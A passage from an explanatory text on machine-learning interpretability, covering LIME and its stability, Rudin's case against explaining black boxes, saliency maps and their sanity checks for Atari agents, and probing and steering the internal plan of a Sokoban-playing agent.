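Here f is the black box, G is a set of understandable models, such as all linear models, and g is any model in that set. π_x measures how close an altered input is to x. L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" means that LIME chooses the g with the smallest total, so ξ(x) is the best compromise between matching the black box near x and staying simple.

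One of the black boxes that Ribeiro and colleagues explained sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". For a single post, LIME works in four steps:

1. Perturb the post by making many copies, each with a random selection of its words removed.
2. Query the black box by running it on every copy z and recording the probability f(z) that it gives to one of the two classes.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows.
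4. Fit a linear model g to the results by making L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible, where z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain in the copy.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K words by setting Ω to infinity for any model that uses more. Each word's weight then shows how strongly the word pushed the output towards one class or the other.

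The newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back from training, but LIME's explanation of its prediction for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This implausible explanation was valuable because it revealed a real fault that the accuracy figure did not show.

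LIME would also do better than the auditor's surrogate at the bank if its attributes included both income and postcode. Some of its altered applications would change the income but keep the postcode, and the black box's outputs would show that income made no difference. Each query is a small intervention on the original model, which brings LIME closer to direct inspection than a tree fitted to past decisions is.

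But LIME can only give weight to the features it is given. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". For images, LIME greys out patches, which cannot show that the model relied on the colour of the whole picture. LIME's linear model will also fit badly if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input being explained.

Changing attributes independently can also produce inputs that would never occur in reality. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a dishonest developer can exploit a model's behaviour on such inputs to produce harmless-looking explanations that hide its bias.

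### Stability and the number of queries

LIME alters copies of the input at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) identifies this as the most frequent criticism of the method. The severity of this instability depends on the data, the number of queries and how stability is measured.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, found LIME very stable on eight tabular datasets. They compared the weights from repeated runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions, and found averages from 0.980 to 0.999. The linear models were much less successful at reproducing the black box's outputs near the input, accounting for between 24.3% and 88.6% of the variation in them. On the California house-price data, stability was 0.999 but the linear models accounted for only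 29.7% of the variation, so LIME gave nearly the same poor approximation every time. A more flexible surrogate, a decision tree with gradual rather than sharp splits, raised the share to 96.0% and lowered stability only to 0.973.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, report that LIME's linear model often fails to match the black box's output even for the input it is explaining, because LIME's objective doesn't require it to. They add that requirement to their own linear explanations.

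Patel found larger differences between runs than Bouyahia and Kalogeratos did. The black box, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel explained its outputs for 120 people with LIME and with SHAP, a related method that divides the gap between an output and the average output among the attributes. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs. Patel also grouped ages into bands before the forest received them. In four of the six versions tested, this changed LIME's weight for age no more than running LIME again did. Grouping the ages barely affected how the attributes were ranked, so a reader could trust the ranking more than the exact weights.

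LIME's reported stability may come partly from how it makes its altered copies. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) covers 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, repeated runs of standard LIME always picked the same top attributes. The average overlap between runs in those six fell to 0.575 with a variant that samples differently and repairs the altered inputs.

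More queries make the results steadier. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) took LIME's rankings from 1,024 queries as a reference and tested on ten inputs how well fewer queries reproduced them. The correlation was roughly 0.6 with 128 queries, 0.73 with 256 and 0.79 with 512. Researchers do not agree on how many to use. Patel used 5,000 for each LIME explanation, while *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200.

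*The Query Channel* (2026) gives a theoretical minimum. To identify which k parts of an input matter, out of d, a method needs more than

(k/C) log₂(d/k)

queries, where C is the most information, in bits, that one query can provide. Finding the 5 words that matter in a 100-word text would therefore take at least 22 queries if each provided a full bit, and about 216 if each provided a tenth of a bit. This is only the cost of finding the words, not of estimating their weights.

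The time LIME takes to explain an output depends on the black box. With 5,000 queries, Ribeiro and colleagues explained an output of a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one output of the image classifier Inception took about ten minutes. LIME needs a new set of queries for every explanation, whereas an extracted tree needs many queries during construction and none afterwards.

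### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should use interpretable models, which people can understand directly, instead of black boxes explained by surrogates. Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. If it were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Every explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong in some cases. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell whether a given explanation is correct can't trust either the surrogate or the black box.

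Taken literally, the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be converted into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every input. If that tree is small enough to read, Rudin's conclusion follows and the tree should replace the forest. If it is enormous, it still matches the forest exactly but explains very little. Rudin's argument is strongest against the hope that a complex black box can have a surrogate that is exact, complete and short.

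An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. "The classifier labelled this image a wolf because of the snow" leaves out almost everything the classifier computed, but it may be true. Rudin's argument applies to explanations that stand in for a whole model. It is weaker against a claim about one cause of one output, if someone can test that claim on the original model.

Wrong explanations may be a bigger problem in cases where the two models agree than in the 10% where they disagree. Anyone who can run both models on a case will notice a disagreement, but comparing outputs would never have revealed that the bank's surrogate gave 46 people the wrong reason for their refusal, because the models agreed in those cases. Rudin makes the same point with the example of race and criminal history, and it is a stronger objection to surrogates than the argument about perfect fidelity.

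Whether to use an interpretable model from the start depends on how much accuracy it would lose. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful attributes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending equally well. A simple model also leaves less room for clerical error. If people make mistakes in 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

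Craven and Shavlik's results are less favourable to Rudin, since their networks beat the trees trained directly on the data by 3 to 13.5 percentage points. However, those trees were built with 1990s methods, and the trees extracted from the networks, which are also readable, made up part of the difference. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. For tabular data, it is sensible to try a simple model first and measure how much accuracy, if any, it loses.

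*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) tested how well people could use the two kinds of explanation. 400 French adults imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them credit. One group received the points system of a transparent model, and another received a SHAP explanation of which attributes had influenced a neural network's output. The two models were about equally accurate. Participants then answered two questions on each of three topics, for a maximum score of 2 per topic.

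| What the questions tested | No explanation | Transparent model | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attributes counted for or against them | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| How to change the application | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 |
| What would happen in other cases | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 |

SHAP was better at showing people which factors had counted in the decision, but it barely helped them work out what to do next. Even so, people who received a SHAP explanation felt significantly more able to change their application than people who received none. This supports Rudin's preference for transparent models, at least for people who want to reapply.

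*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without replicating a model's reasoning. Medicine relies on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to describe how the experts reached their judgements, and Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard. They cite a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with the black box's output and a saliency map than with the output alone. This result shows that post-hoc explanations can help, but it is not direct evidence for surrogates.

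Their best argument for surrogates concerns functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how a model's output will change when its input changes. A doctor who can do this knows something useful about the model, regardless of how it works internally. This is a reasonable standard, but a surrogate can fail it. The bank's surrogate has 92% fidelity on the original applicants but makes the wrong prediction when someone's income changes.

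Hatherley and colleagues concede something similar in a footnote about a manager who blames the budget for rejecting a proposal but is really worried about their own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but it is a poor guide to action, because the manager would still say no if the money were available. Similarly, an applicant from postcode A who followed the surrogate's explanation would find a better-paid job, apply again and still be refused.

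## Mapping which parts of the input the original network uses

Changing one entry on a loan application and rerunning the bank's own model showed that the surrogate's reason was false. Saliency maps apply the same idea to every part of an input, usually an image. Unlike LIME, most of them don't fit a second model.

### Gradient saliency

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for one output, such as the class "robin" or the move "left", the map for an input x is

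E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. In a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the map consists of the model's own weights. In a deep network, the gradient differs from one input to the next. It takes little computation, because a single backward pass (a run through the layers in reverse, which training also requires) gives the values for all pixels at once.

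A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, which can be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains saturation, in which a network's score rises with the strength of a feature and then levels off. Say the score equals the feature's strength, x, up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map misses the feature, even though removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline input to the real one and multiplying by the difference between them. Here the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the score.

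Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, raise a different objection. The gradient shows which change to the input would raise an output, but that change often has no physical meaning. It may be a scatter of slightly brighter pixels that the game would never draw. The researchers found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret and looked for a change that a person could picture.

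### Blurring one patch at a time

Their method blurs a small part of the screen and reruns the policy. For the frame I_t at time t, and a point (i, j) on it, the altered frame is

Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I_t) ⊙ M(i, j).

A(I_t) is a blurred copy of the whole frame, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and M(i, j) is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades to zero around it. The result is blurred near (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain, whereas covering it with a grey square, though simpler, would add edges and a new colour. Greydanus and colleagues note that a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that an image contains an elephant.

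The saliency of the point is half the squared change in the policy's logits, the raw scores that the network gives to the moves before turning them into probabilities:

S_π(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I_1:t) − π_u(I′_1:t)‖².

Here π_u stands for the logits, I_1:t for all the frames so far, and I′_1:t for the same frames with only the latest one blurred. If blurring changes the logits for up, stay and down from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1, the saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. The agents also estimate the reward they can expect from the current position, and the researchers made a separate map for that estimate in the same way.

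Earlier work explained Atari agents using a simpler model that approximated their behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues object that this analysis happens outside the network, so it can't give insight into what the policy perceives. They argue that for users to trust the policy, explanations should come directly from it and be clear to non-experts. Trust is a weak reason to prefer direct explanations, since people also trust false ones. The better reason is that a simpler model can produce the same moves as the policy from different causes, and examining the policy itself avoids this problem.

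Such a map would distinguish the two frogs that the Frogger generator could not. Blurring the approaching car should change the logits of the frog that responds to cars, but the map of the frog replaying its list would be blank.

### The cost of a map

The agents receive frames of 80 by 80 pixels. Blurring around every pixel would take 6,400 runs of the network per frame, so Greydanus and colleagues used every fifth pixel in each direction and filled in the rest of the map by interpolation. The cost is then

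- (80/5)² = 16² = 256 runs on blurred frames,
- plus 1 run on the original frame, which makes 257,
- times 2,000 frames for an episode, which makes 514,000.

Playing the same episode takes 2,000 runs. The map for the expected reward requires no extra runs, because the same network produces both outputs. Blurring around every pixel, rather than at spaced points, would raise the total to 12.8 million runs.

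In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) timed the method on a single graphics card. One map took 2.62 seconds with blurs three pixels in radius, spaced three pixels apart, and 22.84 seconds with a radius and spacing of one pixel. At the faster setting, mapping a 2,000-frame episode would take almost an hour and a half. That is practical for research but too slow for a running commentary, which a rationale generator can provide.

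### What the maps showed

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders until they played better than people. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From ordinary video, the researchers thought the agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. The saliency video suggested otherwise, because while the agent lined up its shot, blurring its own paddle changed its logits, but blurring almost anything else, including the ball, hardly did. After the shot, the saliency centred on the ball.

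They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent by learning a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent always behave in the same way. If so, the agent resembled the frog with the memorised list.

This is a good hypothesis, but the map is not enough to confirm it. The blur affects only the current frame, and the agent has a memory of earlier frames, so an agent that had already worked out where the ball was heading would also be indifferent to a blurred ball. In a preliminary experiment, a small change to the agent's memory had its largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle, which is also consistent with the agent having worked out the ball's path. Changing that path in mid-flight would help to distinguish tracking the ball from replaying moves, since only an agent that was tracking the ball would adjust.

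For a firmer test, the researchers added "hint pixels" along the top of the screen in all three games and trained agents to predict the moves of a strong expert agent. The pixels encoded the expert's most likely move for some agents but were random for the control agents, which had to use the game itself. After three million frames, every agent scored at least as well as a person. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

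Thirty-one students watched an overfit agent and a control agent play Breakout, first in plain video and then with saliency maps added, and said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The group was small, and the improvement amounts to seven people, from 11 to 18. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing might account for some of the improvement. The students' comments suggest that the maps accounted for most of it, because those who changed their minds generally said they had noticed one agent concentrating on "the green dots". When asked what the overfit agent mainly used, 67.7% named the ball after the plain video, and the same share named the hint pixels after the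 saliency video.

Unlike the participants in the robot study, these students had to answer a question with a right answer, and a true measurement helped them get it. But Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified a saliency map only for the hint pixels, which they had inserted themselves. That case was also easy to interpret, because hint pixels have no function in Breakout and an agent that depends on them can only be copying the answer. An agent could depend on a paddle or a gap in a wall for many reasons.

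### Testing the stories told about the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps of game-playing agents. In a set of 90 papers, they found 46 claims, from 11 papers, that relied on such maps. In all 46, the researchers took a salient region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support. Eight of the claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including the account of the Pong shot, and none of these had such support. Some claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent playing a submarine game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

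Atrey and colleagues then tested three typical claims on their own agents. They used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games whose state researchers can set directly. Unlike blurring, moving an object in ToyBox produces a frame that could appear in the normal game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, known as a tunnel, lets the ball bounce above the bricks and score quickly. Saliency maps of strong agents often highlight the area around the tunnel, and researchers have taken this as evidence that the agents aim for it. If an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the area around the tunnel should stay salient when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Shifting the ball and paddle sideways too did not restore the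 original pattern. This is evidence against the claim that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, though it might still have learned to aim at a gap where one usually appeared.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent may have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers tried resetting the displayed score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it still, and counting it down from 3,000. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to its original pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 with a method that masks whole objects, and between −0.10 and −0.02 with the blurring method.

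The Amidar result partly supports the saliency map. The map marked the score as salient, and altering the score did harm the agent's performance. But the map did not show how the agent used the score, or that its play was deteriorating.

In Amidar maps, enemies also seem to viewers to become more salient as they approach, which suggests that the agent is watching for them. During ordinary play, the blurring method showed weak correlations between distance and saliency, from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues deliberately moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13. Most of the original pattern probably came from something else that varies during play, such as where on the board these encounters happen.

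They recommend using saliency maps as exploratory tools for generating hypotheses, not as explanations. To make a claim testable, they say researchers should specify which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results.

### How a true measurement supports a false story

The clearest case is Pong, where the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball up and down, so the heights of the two are almost perfectly correlated, as *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains. One trained agent had been using the opponent's paddle to judge the height of the ball. It easily beat the opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball once researchers had hidden the opponent. Saliency maps of trained agents mark the ball and both paddles, but the natural interpretation, given in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks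 to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), is that the agent watches its opponent in order to send the ball past it.

The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle as something the agent's output depended on. The viewer then inferred a false purpose from an idea of how a sensible person plays. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly filled a gap in their knowledge with a cause that sounded right. A method that measures the original network can therefore still end in rationalisation, with the viewer producing the rationale instead of a generator. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp et al. (2019) call their own maps rationalizations. From one frame of a shooting game, they suggest that the agent may know its laser will hit and be moving away for that reason.

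The blurring method's formula can be misread in other ways. It squares the changes in the logits and adds them up over all the moves, so the result doesn't show which move a region favours, or whether the region affects the choice at all. If a blur raises the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 3 and 2, the saliency is ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 6, but the probabilities of the three moves stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. A blur that changes two logits from 1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1 reverses the agent's preference, but the saliency is only 0.01.

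A saliency map also shows where the network is responding but not which concept it is responding to. One patch of a Breakout screen may be at once a gap in the wall, the wall's left edge and the place where the ball tends to go next. To find out which of these the agent responds to, a researcher has to change one and keep the others the same, and blurring the patch cannot do this.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, do this by editing the game's memory while it runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. In a road-crossing game, all the cars stop. The researchers argue that only changes like these can expose a shortcut, and they mostly chose changes that make a game no harder for people. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested scored significantly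 worse on the altered versions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses specially built versions of Pong, and turns the maps into numbers so that researchers can compare agents without judging pictures by eye.

### Randomising the network

So far the measurements themselves have held up, but some popular saliency methods produce maps that may depend very little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this, using image classifiers.

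The model parameter randomisation test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down. This erases everything the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change completely. The data randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on the mislabelled images. This network memorises the wrong labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on its training images while doing no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should look quite different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

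| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the score at each pixel | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation | Fails |
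| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from a baseline | Mixed |

Randomising the top layers immediately scrambled the signs of the values, so the correlation with the original map fell to about zero. The result was still mixed because a method that multiplies the gradient by the input leaves the input's shape in the map, whatever the gradient is. If the input is a handwritten digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero and so is its value in the map. The digit stays visible even if the network is random, and an analyst could easily take this as a sign that the network has recognised it.

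Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a trained model. Some of the maps were very similar to that output. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird", so a person checking the map by eye will tend to approve it.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that do not modify the gradients were sensitive to randomised weights.

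### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a map should depend on the model but argue that the choice of images distorted the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. In that case, maps from the trained and untrained networks should look alike, and the similarity does not indicate a flaw in the method.

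Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right map was known and an untrained network could not produce it. In one, each image held two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a particular group determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, and the plain gradient marked only the espresso for the trained network but marked both photographs for an untrained one. They conclude that the tests, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

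Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a method could ignore the network, output random noise and still get close to the best possible score on the original test. The test compares two maps and gives a better score the less similar they are, and two patterns of random noise are hardly similar at all. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

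Binder and colleagues add that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. They also ranked the methods by hiding the regions each map marked as important and measuring how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test, although it ranked below them on the randomisation test.

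Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise before the comparison. This slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods, from 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another. The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, so it does not need to measure how similar two maps are.

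The objections weaken the original ranking, but not the principle that a method can't explain a network if its map stays the same however the network changes. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because noise can also pass.

Huber and colleagues applied the weight randomisation test to Atari agents, using 1,000 states from each of four games and five explanation methods that alter the input. Most of the methods produced maps that depended clearly on the trained weights. But randomising the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of move, changed the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method comparatively little. This was because the method's formula sums the changes in score over all moves. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change in the chosen move's score, the maps depended far more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with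 black patches made almost no difference.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The most common tests of faithfulness are now deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from an image in order of their supposed importance and tracks the network's score, which should fall quickly. Insertion starts with every pixel removed and restores the most important ones first, so the score should rise quickly. The result of each test is the area under the curve of the network's score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to give one figure for each of 1,000 images. It also reports how long each method takes, and runs randomisation and robustness tests on only 100 images because those tests need a lot of computation.

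Any test that removes pixels has to replace them with something, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. Huber and colleagues measured insertion on a Pac-Man agent. When they filled the hidden parts of the screen with black, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 and random maps scored 0.53. When they used random noise instead, the same method scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. On some tests in two other games, random maps beat every method.

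Researchers have responded by averaging over several replacements. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses black, the average colour and a blurred copy. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, the size of the removed pieces also matters, as does whether the test tracks the class the network predicted or the correct one. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark that removed the supposedly important pixels and retrained the network without them, in which several methods did hardly better than a random ranking. With language models, some methods' scores cause a test to remove more text than others do, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the difference.

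Measures of faithfulness also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work in which the method that came first on one measure often came last on another, and it advises researchers to use several measures and report where they conflict. This matters more now that some methods optimise deletion and insertion scores directly, because a high score on the measure a method was trained on would be weak evidence by itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* presents a method that optimises the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, and *Learn to Rank* includes further tests to show that its results are not just a product of what it optimises.

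*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) lists another common group of tests, which check whether a map highlights the object that people have marked in the picture. These tests measure how closely a map matches people's markings, so an accurate map of the wolf classifier would score poorly because it would highlight the snow.

A more promising approach is to use cases where the right answer is known. *ConEx* (2026) reports results on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds from which researchers can remove a beak, wing, foot, eye or tail. Running the classifier on pictures with and without each part shows how much that part mattered, and the altered picture is still a proper picture of a bird.

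Maier and colleagues want the same certainty for something far more complicated. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can flow through, and it exactly reproduces the reference version's memory and screen on all 64 games they tried. Because every step from the joystick to the screen is known, researchers can check whether a map of that process is right. The team's first demonstration traces the joystick's effect on the picture. It explains how the console works, but not why an agent playing on it acts as it does.

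## Examining and changing the network's internal activations

Saliency maps can't show which concept a network is responding to. Its activations might, because the network calculates its output from them.

Researchers who inspect activations usually go through five steps:

1. Record the activations while the network processes many inputs.
2. Find features, which are neurons or directions in activation space that respond to an identifiable concept. A direction is a fixed mix of neurons, such as two parts of one neuron to one part of another.
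3. Name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it.
4. Trace how the features affect one another and the output.
5. Intervene on a feature to test the explanation.

The first three steps can only show that a feature and a concept tend to occur together. Supporting a claim about what caused an output requires the fifth step.

### Image networks and the trouble with single neurons

To find out what a neuron in an image network responds to, researchers can start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. This technique is called feature visualisation. Like a saliency map, it uses gradients, but it uses them to create a new image. That image might be full of curves, fur or wheels, which suggests a name for the neuron.

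Many neurons were hard to name. In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, so its activation alone isn't enough to tell which of the two is in the picture. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers therefore began to look for features in directions in activation space instead, and they usually had to train another model to find them.

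### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. Agents of this type solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before moving. They may be using the time to plan, but a large collection of learned habits might produce the same behaviour, so the researchers looked for a plan in the activations.

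Each of the agent's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never".

They tested this with probes, which are simple models that learn to predict a chosen concept from a network's activations. For each of the five possible answers k, the probe computes a score

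l_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers at the square, w_k is a list of 32 learned weights, and the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. Each probe has only 160 weights, which leaves it little capacity to work out a plan of its own.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the contents of the square instead of the activations. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four directions in the middle layer. An F1 score of 1 is perfect, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

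| What the probe predicts | From the activations | From the board |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next step onto the square | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| The next push of a box off the square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |

The square's own contents predict little about its future, so they are a weak baseline. When the board-based probes used a three-by-three patch of squares, their scores for pushes rose to between 0.40 and 0.42, still far below the 0.93 to 0.94 from activations. The researchers also tested whether the agent instead stores its plan as a list of its next ten moves. They rejected this idea because probes for those moves did only slightly better with the activations than with the board.

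When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive updates. When the researchers added a wall across a route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in some levels but not in others.

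All this could still be a by-product that the rest of the network ignores. To find out whether the agent used the plan, the researchers changed it by adding a probe's weights to the activations at chosen squares:

g′ = g + w_k.

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a level as a success only if the agent solved it by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of a similar size. They tried 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box had two routes.

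| Layer | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control with random weights matters because even an arbitrary change to the activations sometimes sent the agent the long way round, and the success rate varied greatly from one random set to another. The result for boxes is therefore fairly weak in the first layer but strong in the third. Bush and colleagues also used levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of 200 such levels unaided, but adding the right plan to its activations let it solve levels it would otherwise fail.

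The revised version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) objects that most levels in this kind of test are too simple to require long-term planning. This objection limits what the experiment shows about difficult puzzles, but it does not undermine the finding that the plan affects the agent's route.

### From a probe to the mechanism

A probe is a second model, trained only to predict. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) show how this can mislead. They studied an agent of the same design without using probes, examining each of its 96 channels by hand. A channel is one of the numbers that the network holds for every square.

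The researchers could read parts of the plan directly in 59 of the channels, which they called path channels. One of these is high on the squares from which a box will go right. The other 37 channels mostly hold short-term information or the positions of objects, and 21 of those had no pattern that the researchers could identify. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

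The researchers then tried to make the agent choose a different move by changing the channels or by using probes. For box movement, changing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and using a probe worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movement, changing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using a probe 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The bank's surrogate went wrong in the same way when it used income in place of postcode.

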